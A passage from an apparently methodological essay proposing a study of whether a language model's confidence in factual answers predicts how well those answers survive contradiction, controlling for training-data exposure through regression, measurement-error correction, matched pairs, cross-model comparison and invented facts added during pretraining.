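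Implanted facts can also differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to exposure. In a stricter probing test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to separate false facts from true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This pattern might reflect disbelief in the less plausible facts. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that style.

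Other studies, designed to investigate how models learn facts or handle conflicts between them, have built training data that avoid some of these problems. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) continues the pretraining of existing models on invented people, a few of whom appear very often and most of whom appear rarely, as in real text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* trains models from scratch on biographies mixed with educational web pages, so the invented facts compete with ordinary text from the start. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives 1,000 invented people conflicting biographies and another 1,000 consistent ones, then trains a second model with one biography from each conflicting pair removed. This sets how often the model sees the rival answer as well as the original, which no experiment with real facts has done.

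## A study design that separates confidence from exposure

The biography experiment controlled exposure but reported only group averages, while the studies that recorded confidence for each question relied on page views to estimate exposure. The proposed design below would combine the strengths of both, and most of its parts come from published studies. One arm tests real facts in a model whose training text is public, and the other tests invented facts.

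### Collecting the data

The first arm needs a model that can answer many factual questions and has a published training corpus. LMEnt has the best entity labels, but its largest model answered only 7.4% of PopQA correctly, or about 1,000 of the 14,000 questions. Gottesman and colleagues report 13.9% for OLMo-2-1B, so a larger OLMo 2 model is a better choice. The researcher should use the checkpoint from the end of its first training stage, as Nishida and colleagues did.

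The facts should cover the whole range of exposure within each relation (a kind of fact, such as a film's director). For each one, the researcher would:

1. Ask the question in a fresh session and record the first answer, right or wrong.
2. Measure the model's confidence in that answer in a separate session. The main measure is the answer's probability, averaged over several wordings of the question and converted to log-odds.
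3. Count how often the subject appears with the first answer in the training text. If that answer is wrong, count the subject with the correct answer too.
4. Choose three rival answers of the right type that appear with the subject often, rarely and never, and count each pair. Reject impossible rivals, such as a director who died before the film was made.
5. Open a new session for each rival, show the model its first answer, contradict it with the rival and ask again.
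6. Record whether the model repeats its first answer, adopts the rival or does something else. The answer survives if the model repeats it, even if it was wrong.

Separate sessions prevent the contradiction from affecting the confidence score, as it may have done in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The choice of measure also matters. In that experiment, 91% of Gemini's ratings were the maximum of 5, which left little variation for prediction. Jeripity Venkata reports that semantic entropy had a correlation of only 0.003 with resistance to the context in the DynamicQA study. The researcher should therefore name the main measure in advance and report sample agreement and P(True) alongside it.

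How often a subject appears with rival answers matters because a model may favor whichever answer it has seen most often with that subject. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. In their example, Barack Obama's name appears most often with Chicago, although he was not born there. They estimated that such associations significantly affected the predictions of the 32 models they studied.

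Full entity linking of OLMo 2's training text would take about 15 years at the speed achieved for LMEnt. Labelling LMEnt's text, which is about 0.09% of the size, took five days on eight processors. A faster method is to find candidate passages by string search and link entities only in a sample of them.

A pilot study should set the strength of the challenge so that about half of the answers survive it, because that leaves the most variation to explain. If nearly every answer survives or nearly every answer changes, no predictor can do well.

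### The regression

Let p be the probability that a first answer survives one challenge. The regression is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × ln(1 + exposure) + b₃ × ln(1 + rival exposure) + b₄ × correct + c(relation)

Exposure is the count for the first answer, and "correct" is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Adding one to each count allows for counts of zero. The term c(relation) gives each relation its own baseline, so that a difference between capitals and film directors isn't counted as an effect of confidence. If b₁ is 0.3, raising confidence from 75% to 98% (an increase of about 2.8 in log-odds) multiplies the odds of survival by about 2.3.

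The regression should estimate the direction of the exposure effect instead of assuming it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that in one setting, models resisted evidence less on rules they had seen more often. The effect may also level off at high counts, which the regression could capture by replacing the logarithm with a separate term for each band of counts.

Three challenges to the same fact do not provide three independent results. For example, if a study challenges each of 2,000 facts three times and responses to the same fact correlate at 0.5, the 6,000 responses contain only about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. Jeripity Venkata handled repeated questions with generalized estimating equations, which treat all responses to one item as a cluster when calculating uncertainty.

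If the analysis doesn't adjust for correctness, confidence could appear to predict firmness when it only separates known facts from guesses. But adjusting for it means comparing correct answers only with other correct answers, which brings back the distortion from keeping only the correct ones. The researcher should report results with and without the adjustment. If b₁ differs greatly between them, the data are inconclusive.

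### Measuring what confidence adds

Incremental validity here is how much adding confidence to the regression improves its predictions for new facts. The researcher divides the facts into five groups, keeping all challenges to the same fact in one group, and fits the regression to four of them, once with confidence and once without. Both versions then predict survival in the fifth group. Each group serves as the test group once.

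A suitable score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to what happened. Suppose adding confidence raises an answer's predicted chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.7. If the answer survives, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.36. If it doesn't, the loss rises from 0.92 to 1.20. Incremental validity is the average reduction in loss over all the test facts. It can be negative, whereas adding a predictor never makes an ordinary regression fit its own data worse.

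The same comparison can test whether coherence with related knowledge helps predict stability. It does if adding Xu and colleagues' neighbor score improves predictions that already use exposure and confidence.

Even if confidence improves the predictions, it may simply measure exposure more accurately than the count does.

### How a noisy count produces a false result

Residual confounding is the confounding that remains after an imperfect adjustment. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of the heat left a correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of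 their variation reflected the real temperature. Adjusting for them left a spurious association in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

Page views could mislead a study of confidence in the same way. In the earlier example, exposure correlates with confidence at 0.6 and with stability at 0.5, and adjusting for it reduces the correlation between confidence and stability from 0.30 to zero. Suppose the researcher has only a popularity measure with a reliability of 0.6. Random error multiplies its correlations by √0.6, or about 0.77, so it correlates with confidence at 0.46 and with stability at 0.39. Adjustment subtracts their product, 0.18, from 0.30 and rescales the difference, giving a partial correlation of about 0.15 instead of zero.

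A larger sample makes this false result more convincing. With 100 facts, the correlation of 0.15 would be significant in a standard test about 30% of the time. With 1,000 facts, it would be significant more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is to measure exposure in several ways and treat it as a latent variable, one that each measure captures only imperfectly. If two equally good measures have independent errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability, which is 0.6 in the example. Dividing the observed correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 by √0.6 recovers the true values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the partial correlation falls to zero. A structural equation model makes this correction while estimating the effect of confidence. Averaging three such measures would raise the reliability to 0.82 but still leave a false partial correlation of about 0.07.

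The errors in the exposure measures must have different causes. Page views and link counts both measure fame, so a statistical model built on those two would treat fame as exposure. Better measures would be a count of string matches within the same sentence, a count based on entity linking, and an estimate from people who read a sample of passages and check which ones state the fact. Both counts include some passages that don't state the fact, and the human estimate can show how much this matters.

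If only one measure is available, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example, the partial correlation is 0.15 if the popularity measure is perfectly reliable, but falls to 0.10 at a reliability of 0.8, 0.06 at 0.7 and zero at 0.6. The claim that confidence adds information would then hold only if popularity were a more reliable measure than it probably is.

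Correcting for unreliability requires more data. The table gives the approximate number of observations that Westfall and Yarkoni needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real partial correlation, in simulations where the covariate was strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome.

| Reliability of the covariate | Partial correlation 0.3 | Partial correlation 0.2 | Partial correlation 0.1 |
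|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 1,200 | 2,300 | Probably tens of thousands |

These simulations used a continuous outcome. A yes-or-no record of survival contains less information, so the study would need more facts than the table suggests.

### Matching facts within a relation and count band

The researcher can check the regression by matching facts. Each pair contains two facts from the same relation whose exposure counts fall in the same narrow band, such as 100 to 200 documents, and whose rivals also have similar counts. The model has high confidence in one fact and low confidence in the other. The researcher challenges both and, among the pairs where the model kept only one answer, counts how often it was the more confident one.

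Elazar and colleagues used a related method, comparing cases within each level of co-occurrence and then averaging over the levels. Suppose 60% of facts are rare and 40% are frequent. Among the rare facts, 50% of confident answers and 40% of unconfident ones survive. Among the frequent facts, 85% of confident answers and 80% of unconfident ones survive. The average difference, weighted by the number of facts at each level, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. If the model answers confidently on 20% of the rare facts and 80% of the frequent ones, a comparison that ignored exposure would give a difference of about 30 points.

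Unlike regression, matching doesn't require the researcher to assume a shape for the effect of exposure. It also shows where no comparison is possible. If the model is confident about every capital that appears in 100,000 documents, the researcher has no low-confidence capitals to pair with them, and a regression would have to extrapolate.

Matching excludes facts that have no suitable partner. Most of these will probably be very rare or very common, so the result applies mainly to facts of middling frequency. The narrower range can also weaken the correlation between confidence and stability. If 70% of the more confident answers and 60% of the less confident ones survive, and survival within a pair is otherwise unrelated, the study needs about 360 pairs to detect the difference 80% of the time. Finding those pairs could require several thousand facts.

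Matching facts on a noisy count leaves some confounding by exposure. If two facts have the same count but the model is more confident in one, that fact may have appeared more often in the training data. Restricting the pairs to facts on which several counts agree would reduce this problem but also shrink the sample.

### Using another model's confidence

If a model's confidence partly reflects how that particular model holds a fact, it should predict the fact's stability in that model better than another model's confidence does. To test this, the researcher runs the regression with the second model's confidence in place of the first's, and then with both. The second model's confidence must be measured on the first model's answer. If OLMo's answer is Trikonis, the researcher uses the probability that the other model assigns to Trikonis, even if that model's own answer would have been Nutter.

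Moran and Whiting compared a model's own replies with the average reply of many models. An average is less noisy than one model's score, so it could perform better even if the individual score contained some private information. A fairer test compares two models of similar accuracy, using the same number of samples from each. The test should also run in both directions, since one model may have a better confidence measure.

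LMEnt allows a stricter test. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same text for the same numbers of passes, so each fact has the same exposure in all three. If the 1-billion-parameter model's confidence predicts that model's stability better than the 600-million-parameter model's confidence does, a difference in exposure cannot be the reason. The difference could still come from model size or random variation in training. In that case, the confidence would carry information specific to the model, but that would not make the information a belief.

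If both models' confidence predicts stability equally well, it may reflect a shared feature of the facts, such as an easily guessed name, or the wording of the questions. Moran and Whiting found that a classifier using only surface features of SQuAD questions predicted which answers were correct hardly better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.502 for GPT-4o and 0.536 for Claude 3 Haiku. But wording could still affect confidence without affecting correctness, so the regression should include simple features such as question length.

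### Invented facts with equal exposure and different support

Elazar and colleagues describe retraining on altered text as the classic way to show causation, and as highly impractical for large models. Adding invented facts to a later stage of pretraining is a cheaper substitute. The proposed experiment uses 900 facts, such as "Odra Senn directed *Velmora*". Each fact appears in 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, and in one of three kinds of text:

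- **Copies:** every document repeats one passage.
- **Rewordings:** the documents use different words but all rely on the same press release.
- **Corroboration:** the wording varies in the same way, but the documents come from separate sources and include details that fit together. For example, a local newspaper places Senn in the town where the film was shot, during the month of filming.

This gives nine groups of 100 facts. Every document has the same length and connects the film with its director exactly once. The rewordings contain unrelated details about Senn and *Velmora* in place of the supporting ones, so that corroborated facts don't benefit merely from having more text about the same names. Comparing copies with rewordings shows the effect of varied language, and comparing rewordings with corroboration shows the effect of better support.

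The researcher assigns the facts to groups at random and runs the training three times, with each fact appearing in a different kind of text each time. This prevents an unusually memorable name from affecting the results for only one kind. At 300 tokens per document, each run needs about 100 million tokens of invented text. The researcher spreads these documents through ordinary training, then continues training without them for a period so that the test does not measure only recent learning.

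The researcher measures confidence and applies the challenges in the same way as for real facts. Exposure is exactly equal within each group, so it cannot produce a correlation there between confidence and stability. The table lists 800 facts for a partial correlation of 0.1 with perfect reliability, so 900 are enough if the researcher measures stability on a continuous scale, such as the fall in the answer's log-odds.

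A final test checks whether an edit also changes related answers. The researcher edits the model to name a different director, whose nationality in the training text differs from Senn's, and then asks for the nationality of the director of *Velmora*. If the model still gives Senn's nationality, the edit has changed one answer without changing what follows from it. As in earlier editing experiments, the editing method could be the cause, so the researcher should also try fine-tuning on documents about the new director.

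### Reading the results

Adjusting for exposure can remove evidence of a real belief if support for a fact rises almost exactly with exposure, as it may in ordinary text. The invented facts can reveal this problem because their support varies while their exposure stays the same.

| Pattern of results | Separate-effects account | Belief-formation account | Several-causes account |
|---|---|---|---|
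| Confidence adds nothing among real facts. Corroboration changes neither confidence nor stability. | Fits well. | Fits poorly, because better support should strengthen a belief. | Fits only if the other causes have little effect. |
| Confidence adds nothing among real facts. Corroboration raises both confidence and stability, and related answers change together. | Does not fit. | Fits well. The adjustment has removed a real belief, because support and exposure rise together in ordinary text. | Possible if the other causes hardly vary among real facts with equal exposure. |
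| Confidence adds information with one count, but not after correction for measurement error. | Fits. The apparent gain was residual confounding. | Fits if exposure almost completely determines the belief. | Gets no support. |
| Confidence still adds information after correction, but another model's confidence predicts stability equally well. | Does not fit, unless the counts share an error. | Possible if the models formed similar beliefs from similar text. | Fits, with a shared cause such as an easily guessed name. |
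| Confidence still adds information after correction, and a model's own confidence predicts its stability best. | Does not fit. | Fits if the belief varies at equal exposure. Related answers should then change with it. | Fits if the other causes differ between models. |
| Rewordings make invented facts more stable than copies do, but corroboration adds nothing. | Fits if varied wording counts as a more effective form of exposure. | Fits poorly, because the model ignores better support. | Fits, with varied wording as another cause. |
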